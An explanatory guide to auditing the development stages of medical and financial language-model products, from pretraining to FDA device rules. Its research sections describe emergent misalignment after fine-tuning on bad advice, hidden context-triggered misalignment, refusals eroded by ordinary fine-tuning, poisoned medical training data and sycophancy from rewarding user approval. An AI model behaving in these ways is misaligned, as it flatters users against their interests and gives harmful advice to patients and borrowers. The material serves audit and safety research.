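# Auditing how medical and financial AI models were built: documentation and evidence for each stage of development

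## How medical and financial models are built in stages, and who runs each stage

Hospitals, banks and insurers increasingly use software that contains a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Usually a supplier trains a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. A builder turns it into a medical or financial product, and a deployer (the hospital, bank or insurer) uses that product. A fault can originate at any of these stages. Auditing how the product was built means finding out what each organisation did, checking that account against evidence and, where the evidence allows, testing which stage produced a given behaviour.

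### The stages of training

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the parameters. A development stage is a phase of training with its own data and objective, which is the score that each change should improve. Each later stage starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved from an earlier stage.

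Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent example. The team trained the largest model, with about 379 billion parameters, to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. No one has to label this data, because the text itself contains the right answers. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining material were synthetic (machine-generated), so an auditor would have to trace other models' output as well as human writing. No one can read a dataset of this size, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledges in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for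 Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that developers typically cannot know everything their datasets contain.

Some suppliers now add a step called mid-training, which keeps the objective of pretraining but uses less text, chosen more carefully. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a smaller open model family whose mid-training used 100 billion. Both teams included examples of following instructions, which an outsider might expect only in a later stage. The legal scholar Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, counts all training after the base model as fine-tuning, and warns that others define the term differently. The name of a stage is therefore weak evidence of its contents, and an auditor does better to ask for the data and objective of every training run.

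Builders can extend pretraining by training the model further on text from one field, with the same kind of objective. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this continued pretraining. One of its examples is EHR-R1, whose developers used 3.5 million patient records.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. These datasets vary enormously in size. The K2 Team fine-tuned its largest model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, while Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, adapted OpenAI's GPT-4o to recognise urgent patient messages with only 280 labelled messages, averaging about 100 words each, for training and testing together. They report 97.5% accuracy on urgency. That figure is a poor guide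 to how the model would do elsewhere, because the messages were so few and all came from one health system in Illinois, but it shows how little data a developer may need to build something that looks like a working product.

Alignment training uses judgements about answers to shape how a model behaves. In preference training, the developer shows the model pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often group fine-tuning and alignment training together as "post-training". In medicine, *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting 7,034 preference examples that physicians had verified. The physicians' role was to correct scoring guides that a language model had drafted.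 The team then condensed the guides into 119 general principles and used them to generate new scoring guides for questions no clinician had examined. A builder could truthfully describe such a product as trained on clinicians' preferences, although much of the training signal would be several steps removed from any clinician's judgement.

Describing development as one stage after another is a simplification. Ettinger and colleagues ran fine-tuning four times in parallel with different settings before choosing a checkpoint. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies of its largest model, each for a different kind of work, then merged their weights into one model in minutes. An audit that counts only training runs would miss this merge, which uses no training data but changes every behaviour that depends on the merged weights.

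*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) offers one way to measure what each stage changes. The method looks for the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when given access to the model's weights. A short program means that the model already contains most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the reported figures are upper limits, based on the shortest programs found. Pretraining first made strong scores reachable, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model well.

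On this evidence, pretraining supplies most of a model's ability, and the later stages make that ability easy to draw out. The tasks tested were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it is only a plausible guess that the result extends to patient messages or credit letters. If it does, a small late stage can greatly change a product's visible behaviour, and a dataset's small size is a bad reason to leave it out of an audit.

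### The parts outside the weights

System prompts, retrieved documents and filters also shape what a user sees, but they are not part of training. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the software places before the user's text. Retrieved documents are passages, such as a hospital's own protocol, that the software looks up and inserts alongside the question. Filters are separate checks that block or redirect certain inputs or outputs. As Ohm points out, prompts and filters don't change the weights. A deployer can change them without creating a new checkpoint, so those changes will not appear in the training record.

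An experiment on patient messages shows how easily an auditor could mistake an effect of retrieval for an effect of training. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested commercial models on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians had found a hazard in 165 of the messages. The team ran each model with a prompt that urged caution, then ran it again after retrieving eight similar, labelled messages and adding them to the input. With the extra examples, the number of hazards caught fell from 49 to 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 53 to 43 for GPT-5.5. Both models also raised fewer false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught almost no hazards either way (3 without the examples and 4 with them). The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain.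 The weights were identical in both runs, but an auditor who compared the results without knowing about the retrieval step might well have looked for a fault in the training.

An audit therefore has to be designed to separate the two. Auditors should hold the prompt, documents and filters constant when they compare checkpoints, and hold the checkpoint constant when they vary any of the others. This is harder if the supplier runs its own filters that the builder cannot switch off.

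### Supplier, builder and deployer

Cost is much of the reason that different organisations run different stages. Ohm put the cost of pretraining at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and fine-tuning at a few dollars to millions. Those figures are from 2024 and fit the largest commercial models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate about $2.75 million, at rental prices, for their 32-billion-parameter model. The work took 56 days, with about 47 spent on pretraining and the other base stages and about nine on everything after. Even at that price, few builders would want to repeat the base stages for a single product.

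Companies often buy or borrow the models they build on. The FDA observes that the companies developing applications usually did not develop the foundation model, and that one foundation model can serve several products. In its example, software that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image could share a model with a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Supply chains can also branch. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that makes a tool for spotting lung cancer on X-rays, buys a voice-recognition model so that doctors can dictate comments, and sells the combination to a hospital. A bank's supply chain can take the same form, with credit files instead of X-rays.

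One organisation can hold two of the three roles of supplier, builder and deployer. Shifa and colleagues did their fine-tuning inside the hospital's own secure cloud environment, which made the hospital's side both a builder and a prospective deployer. Who counts as the builder may therefore depend on which stage an auditor is examining.

Each party usually sees only its own part of the work. The supplier has the pretraining data and early checkpoints, but may never learn which patients or borrowers the product serves. The builder has its own fine-tuning examples and preference data, but may have only remote access to the underlying model, as with GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. The deployer sees the prompts, local documents and outputs, plus whatever paperwork came with the contract. Suppliers and builders withhold information from parties further down the chain to protect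 commercial secrets, and deployers withhold information from those further up to protect patient or customer confidentiality. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, recommends that information flow both ways, with intended uses passed down to the deployer and refinements and actual effects reported back to the developer.

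The gap matters most when the supplier changes its model. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, even when it is built on a third party's foundation model. The agency has asked for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to that model. The two open projects are exceptions to this secrecy. The K2 Team has published its pretraining data and 380 checkpoints covering every training stage, and says developers of other downloadable models rarely release such material.

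### Audit, validation and certification

In an audit of a model's development, someone who did not do the work examines what the companies did at each stage against criteria set beforehand. The auditor then reports whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it, or is not enough to settle it. A bank's internal audit department, an outside firm, or a regulator can carry out the audit if they have access to the evidence.

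Validation is the check that a model is soundly designed and performs as intended in its actual use. The study by Basu and colleagues is almost entirely validation. They set a benchmark in advance for sorting messages without a physician, requiring a tool to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of the harmless messages. No tool or combination of tools met it. A hospital can act on that result immediately, by keeping clinicians involved in the sorting, without knowing which stage of training was at fault. Conversely, an audit can confirm that a builder's entire record is accurate even when the model sorts messages badly.

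Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. It is normally based on earlier tests or audits, and it covers only what they examined. For instance, a certificate for a company's quality-management process is not evidence that a particular model works, and a certificate for one version of a model may not cover the next.

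### Two invented products

The two products below are invented. Both start from the same foundation model, which its supplier has already fine-tuned and put through alignment training. A different builder then adapts the model for each market, so each product's model is fine-tuned twice, first by the supplier and then by the builder.

| | Hospital assistant (invented) | Bank assistant (invented) |
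|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorts patients' messages into emergency, same-day and routine | Drafts the reasons that the bank gives an applicant for a credit decision |
| Builder's fine-tuning | 40,000 past messages with nurses' urgency labels | 25,000 past credit files with the reasons that credit officers wrote |
| Builder's preference training | 6,000 pairs of answers, with clinicians' choice of the better one | 5,000 pairs of drafts, with compliance staff's choice of the better one |
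| Outside the weights | The hospital's system prompt, its retrieved triage protocol, and a filter that sends any mention of self-harm straight to a nurse | The bank's system prompt, the retrieved file and decision factors, and a filter that blocks any mention of a protected characteristic |
| Deployer | A hospital group | A retail bank |

A separate scoring model decides who gets credit, and the bank assistant puts the reasons into words. The assistant would typically fail by giving a fluent, plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

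Suppose the hospital assistant files "chest feels funny since last nite" under routine, and an auditor can establish which stage is responsible. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the stage effect as the difference between the final model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have had without that stage's updates. Knowing the stage effect helps the builder choose a repair, since it can correct bad nurse labels and fine-tune again, but cannot redo the supplier's pretraining and would have to train or filter around a fault that began there. It also helps assign responsibility between companies that would each prefer to blame the other. It shows which other systems to check, because a weakness with informal spelling that came from the supplier could also affect the bank assistant when an applicant writes in to explain a missed payment, while a fault in the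 nurses' labels could not. Finally, it helps the hospital decide what to retest after the repair, because a change at one stage can disrupt whatever later stages built on it.

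## Deciding what to look for at each stage

Auditors cannot test for every possible fault, so it helps to know which faults researchers have produced at each stage. In the most convincing experiments, researchers train copies of a model that differ at only one stage, then ask every copy the same questions. They also train a control copy on the same amount of harmless data, because almost any further training can disturb a model slightly. Several experiments on fine-tuning meet this standard, but the evidence on pretraining and alignment training is more limited.

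### Pretraining

Pretraining experiments are expensive because each comparison requires training another model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining text differed in how it portrayed AI. The model whose pretraining mix gave extra weight to text about AI behaving well was among those that later showed substantially lower rates of misalignment (roughly, malicious or harmful answers). The researchers then fine-tuned all four on each of three sets of bad advice, covering medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. All four became misaligned on all three sets, including the models that had started out best. Pretraining data can therefore affect how a model behaves much later, but a good pretraining record is weak reassurance about a product that a builder has since fine-tuned.

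An auditor of a medical or lending product will probably worry less about text about AI than about false treatment claims or old, discriminatory lending advice. The experiment is only indirect evidence about those, but the concern is still reasonable because pretraining makes a model better at predicting whatever its text contains, true or false.

Standard medical exams may not reveal that a model was trained on corrupted data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on corrupted medical data scored close to clean versions on three widely used medical question sets, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. These models were corrupted through fine-tuning, but it seems fair to guess that the exams would also miss corruption from pretraining, since an exam covers a small part of medicine and an error about one drug would barely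 lower the score. If the auditor suspects a particular kind of false claim in the training text, questions about that claim will be more informative than an overall exam score.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

A model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field can start giving malicious or harmful answers in other fields. Researchers first demonstrated this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to advice. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested every copy with 44 other questions, such as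 "hey I feel bored". An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned whichever field the answers came from, while the copies trained on correct answers did not. One copy was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Nearly a quarter of the test questions were about health, so the test partly overlapped with the training topic of the copy trained on wrong health advice. The car-maintenance copy does not have this problem.

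Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones. This makes auditing harder, because a reviewer would notice an answer telling patients never to see a doctor but could easily miss one bad step in a technical answer. A financial dataset can be just as hard to judge by eye. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes 6,000 financial questions with risky answers, such as putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. A compliance officer who saw one such answer might mistake it for aggressive advice to a customer who wanted risk.

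Reading a sample of the data may not be enough either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced 20%. An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how much of the data is bad, but the sample may miss the most damaging examples. That is a good reason to ask the builder for the whole dataset.

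In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning 12 open models from four families on insecure code and, separately, on reckless medical advice. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the completions. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned in both training runs. Insecure code did so in only 2, and both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters. Part of that difference comes from the test, which includes questions about harm and human safety, so a model that has only learned to give reckless medical advice will do badly on it. On a separate truthfulness test, which overlaps less with the training, 7 of the 12 medically trained models got worse.

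Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on code had learned 93% of the task on average before they became misaligned, and stopping early often avoided the problem with little loss of learning. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 38.6% of the task, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of what the model was supposed to learn. They recommend testing intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. For a medical product, those tests can show when misalignment began, but stopping early is unlikely to solve the problem if the dataset is full of bad advice.

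These experiments all used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. With natural data written by people, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So a few careless labels among the hospital assistant's 40,000 messages would probably not make it recommend crime. They would be more likely to make it repeat the nurses' mistakes. The greater danger is a large batch of unchecked machine-written answers, or a batch from a source with a consistent bias.

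The kind of training data also affects where an auditor should look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. An auditor of an advice product could therefore start by asking it for advice just outside its speciality. For the bank assistant, the auditor might pose as an applicant who has read why the bank refused a loan and asks what to do about debt.

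Wang and colleagues studied why the effects of such narrow training spread in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. They trained the tool on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they suspected that the important patterns form in that stage. If they are right, the model acquired the pattern in pretraining and bad fine-tuning data activated it. The stage effect of the fine-tuning would still be large, but a builder who blamed the supplier's pretraining would be partly right.

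### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nothing in the data is wrong. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, using popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* gives an example closer to business use, in which researchers fine-tuned chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real messages from a booking-support service, paired with replies. The models firmly refused 42.6% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and less than 10% afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information.

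*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation. Its experiments suggest that after harmless fine-tuning, a model can still recognise harmful requests but is more inclined to comply with requests of every kind. This fits the data that builders use. Each of the bank assistant's 25,000 credit files pairs a request for reasons with the reasons, and few if any contain a refusal. If a credit officer later asks for a letter giving an acceptable-sounding reason for a decision that was really based on the applicant's nationality, the builder's version might write it even though the supplier's model might have refused.

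Fine-tuning has had mixed effects on the safety of medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medically fine-tuned models with their base models and found no significant safety benefit overall. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe, UltraMedical had become safer, and the effect in MedGemma depended on the model's size. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that the same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites earlier findings of safety loss in models adapted to finance, biomedicine and law. An auditor should expect ordinary fine-tuning to change a model's safety results, but should not assume that it lowers all of them.

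Some of the measured change may also be noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. One score from before a stage and one from after it are therefore poor evidence of the stage's effect, so the auditor should ask whether the builder repeated the run. A clean screening report does not rule out an effect either, because training data can pass screening and still change a model's behaviour, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) explains.

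### Alignment training

The best-documented fault from alignment training reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. It flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

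OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines scores from several sources, called reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It does not compare models trained with and without the new signal, so it identifies a likely cause but does not measure the effect of this training stage.

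OpenAI checked the update extensively before releasing it. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Anyone who tested ChatGPT between those two changes would have been testing the faulty weights with a new prompt that partly hid the fault.

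*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests built on a false premise, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with the premise for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B did so for 47. Llama3-70B did best, with 21 refusals. The group had already shown that these models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so an exam on drug names would not have revealed the problem.

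GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when the researchers told them in the prompt that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. Both then refused and gave the right reason for 47 of the 50 drugs. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all false requests about cancer drugs, up from 12%, although it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the original behaviour to training that rewards helpfulness, but they did not compare models with and without that training. Their evidence for this cause is therefore mostly circumstantial, although their evidence that the fault exists is strong.

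In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on a related change. They took real conversations, had the chatbot's answers rewritten in a warmer tone with the same intended content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Errors on MedQA rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across the four tests, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when a user stated a wrong belief, and the gap was also larger than usual when the user sounded sad. They also fine-tuned copies of three of the models on the same conversations in a cold tone. These copies did about as well as the originals or better, so the fine-tuning process itself is unlikely to have caused the extra errors.

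When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, whereas a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026). The experiment used fine-tuning rather than a reward signal, so it is not direct evidence about preference training. But clinicians choosing between pairs of answers for the hospital assistant may well prefer the kinder one, and 6,000 such choices could have the same effect on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also found signs of the same trade-off when they only instructed a model to be warm, so a system prompt could be the cause instead.

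The question still applies to newer models. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on medical questions. It found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family were less sycophantic, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment increased with size, so an auditor cannot assume that either large or small models are safer. It also found that raw sycophancy scores were too high, because some models change their answers erratically whatever the user believes. A fair test would subtract those random changes. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests models under more realistic pressure from simulated emergency patients, who push for care that clinical guidelines do not recommend. It suggests that current training methods may be partly responsible when models give in.

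The financial evidence is milder. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested models that look up financial documents before answering, and found low-to-modest drops in performance when a user disputed a correct answer. It also studied cases where information about the user contradicted the correct answer. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that models resist pressure from motivated investors better than people do. Neither paper tested the bank assistant's task, where the pressure would more likely come from a credit officer who already prefers a particular reason.

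### Could testing the finished product be enough?

A hospital could object that most of the work of auditing each development stage is unnecessary, because patients and borrowers deal only with the finished product. An excellent training record doesn't help them if the product gives dangerous advice. If the product works well across a large, realistic test, a training flaw that never shows up harms no one. Testing the product also avoids disputes over the supplier's trade secrets, and the FDA already expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device.

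Several experiments support this view. Basu and colleagues needed no training records to find that every message-sorting tool they tested was unfit to work without a physician. Chen and colleagues exposed sycophancy with 50 drug names and a suitable question. The results on ordinary fine-tuning also count against relying on records, because the 100 models Khan and colleagues studied changed in inconsistent directions. Even a plainly bad dataset is an unreliable predictor, because a record that a builder had used insecure code would have been a false alarm for most of the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

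A finite number of test cases can't rule out rare errors. Suppose the hospital runs 2,000 independent test messages and the assistant makes no dangerous errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by 2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital group with 10,000 messages a week could see 15 dangerous errors weekly. More testing can lower that limit, but the calculation holds only if real messages resemble the test messages.

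*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how testers can miss a fault when they don't know what a model was trained on. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, and its score on a truthfulness test matched the original model's. The researchers then gave the questions a maritime theme. When asked for help with boredom on a fishing trip, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, but it gave none when the same question was about a road trip. A tester who asked only about road trips would not find the fault, and one who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to mention fish.

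The same study gives reason to doubt a popular repair, which is to fine-tune the model on harmless examples. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 such examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and it too gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as computer code, misaligned answers appeared about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 730 answers, all generated with the right kind of prompt, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

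Tests of the finished model did reveal these faults once someone chose the right questions, which is the best defense of product testing. But the researchers knew which questions to choose because they knew what was in the training data. The same could happen with a more ordinary fault in the hospital assistant. If most of the wrong urgency labels came from one kidney clinic, the assistant might do well overall but badly on messages from dialysis patients. An auditor who knew where the labels came from would test those messages separately.

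Researchers have so far found conditional misalignment only in laboratory experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues call their own setup small-scale and artificial. Nobody knows how often real medical or financial datasets produce this kind of fault.

The GPT-4o update supports both testing the finished model and examining how it was trained. A test for sycophancy on the finished model would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI did not run one, but an outsider who knew that the company had started rewarding users' approval would have had an obvious reason to. OpenAI itself knew about the new reward signal and released the update anyway, so information about training is useful only if someone tests for the problems it suggests.

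On balance, tests of the finished product should decide whether a hospital or bank can use it. The training record is most useful for choosing which tests to run, and it becomes essential when a test fails and someone has to fix the fault. Examining the training process is most worthwhile when the product will face situations that the builder's test set barely covers, or when nobody can say where the fine-tuning answers came from.

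### Faults by stage

The signs in the table below are reasons to investigate, but they do not prove which stage caused a symptom, since several stages can produce the same one. An auditor may not have all the evidence listed in the last column. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations reusing publicly available fine-tuned models have only an incomplete account of the training when they must decide whether to deploy, block or patch them.

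| Stage | Typical fault | Visible sign | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | False or outdated claims absorbed from the text | Confident errors on one narrow topic, despite good exam scores | Data sources and filtering rules; the earliest available checkpoint's answers to the same questions |
| Fine-tuning on flawed answers | Harmful advice outside the trained field, or only in contexts that resemble the flawed examples | Good overall results, with failures for one topic, clinic or style of message | The whole dataset and the origin of its answers; test results for intermediate checkpoints and for a control trained on sound answers |
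| Fine-tuning on ordinary answers | Weaker refusals | The product complies with a harmful request that the supplier's model refuses | Safety results before and after the stage, from repeated runs |
| Alignment training | Sycophancy | A correct answer changes when the user disagrees or sounds upset | Reward signals and their weights, or the instructions given to people comparing answers; changes since the last version; testers' written concerns |

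## Finding out what medical regulators require

A builder can refuse a hospital's request for training records, but refusing a regulator is harder. An auditor should therefore find out early which records the law requires the builder to keep, since those ought to exist even if the builder would rather not share them. These requirements apply only to products that count as medical devices, and much of the AI software in hospitals does not.

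### When software is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA does not regulate a product merely because it includes AI, as the law firm Hall Render points out in its summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, such as administrative tools. It has also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided that, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

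The invented hospital assistant would probably fall outside these exclusions. It sorts messages by medical urgency, whereas a tool that only separated billing questions from clinical ones would look administrative. A nurse who sees only the word "routine" also cannot review the reasons for that label. The FDA has been strict about a similar task in radiology. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that in April 2026 the agency refused to exempt several kinds of software from premarket review, including programs that triage scans and notify clinicians.

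Many builders try to keep their products outside medical device regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", often by sticking to administrative work. An auditor should ask for the builder's written reasons for treating its product as a device or not, then compare them with what the product does in realistic use. If a supposedly administrative tool tells patients whether to seek emergency care, that is a serious finding, because the builder may have kept none of the records that device law requires.

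The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI, which leaves no precedent to copy for generative products. Some generative products can still reach patients legally through TEMPO, an FDA pilot in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A hospital offered such a product can't assume that the FDA has reviewed how it was trained.

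### What US manufacturers have to document

The binding rules are general. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation requires device manufacturers to keep records of design and development, including the device's requirements, the tests of whether it met them, and later changes. FDA inspectors can ask to see these records. Since February 2026 the regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that also requires manufacturers to evaluate their suppliers. A builder's fine-tuning should appear somewhere in the design records, but the regulation doesn't specify which datasets, checkpoints or training runs to keep.

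Before selling most moderate-risk devices, a manufacturer must also send the FDA a premarket notification (510(k)) showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. High-risk devices need a fuller application for approval. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025, recommends that these submissions describe how the manufacturer collected its training, tuning and test data, who labelled the data and how, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how the test data were kept separate. The appendices include an example model card and an example public summary with a model card in it.

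Two terms in the draft can mislead a newcomer. Developers use "tuning" data to compare versions of a model and choose settings, not to fine-tune it. "Validation" has the meaning given earlier, but machine-learning engineers often call their tuning data the "validation set", so a builder that reports excellent "validation accuracy" may be quoting a score on data it used to choose the model. The auditor should ask which messages the model was scored on and whether anyone had used them to make a decision during development.

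The document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", so an auditor should check the FDA's guidance database for a final version before citing it. Even final guidance is normally a recommendation, so a missing item is a reason to ask questions but does not by itself show that the builder broke the law. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the American Medical Association welcomed the draft's transparency recommendations and urged the FDA to finalise it. Another commenter complained that the draft encourages monitoring after sale but doesn't require it.

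The draft's biggest weakness for products built in stages is that it reportedly does not cover third-party foundation models. The hospital assistant's builder could describe its 40,000 messages and the nurses who labelled them, but could say very little about the supplier's pretraining data. The draft offers no clear way to handle that gap.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre released a discussion paper on generative AI that does address the problem. According to the FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it is neither draft nor final guidance, sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. The paper consists largely of ideas and, by the count in Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026),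 26 questions. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks the ideas for premarket review appear to fit existing processes, while some of the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

Guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy partly through its decisions on individual devices. Builders may therefore learn more from the first authorisation of a generative device than from the next policy paper.

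#### Rating the risk

The FDA proposes to rate each function of a product on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from providing information without directing anyone, to directing someone to act, to acting under a health professional's supervision, to acting on its own. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares this to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, which considers both the probability and severity of harm. The comparison makes sense because a wrong output is more likely to reach a patient when nobody checks it.

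Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates the first axis by contrasting a risk score for a future cardiovascular event with an instruction to seek emergency care. Many products fall between the two. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A chatbot may also start with general information and drift into instructions after several turns, which an auditor who tests only single questions and answers would miss.

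The hospital assistant is hard to classify. If nurses open messages in order of urgency, its label determines who waits, even though attaching a label sounds like only providing information. The FDA asks about mistakes in both directions because under-escalation can delay needed care, while over-escalation can cause anxiety, unnecessary care and a gradual loss of trust. For a patient whose chest feels strange, under-escalation could be fatal. It would be surprising if the FDA treated the assistant as low-risk on the second axis, but reasonable reviewers could disagree about where it belongs on the first.

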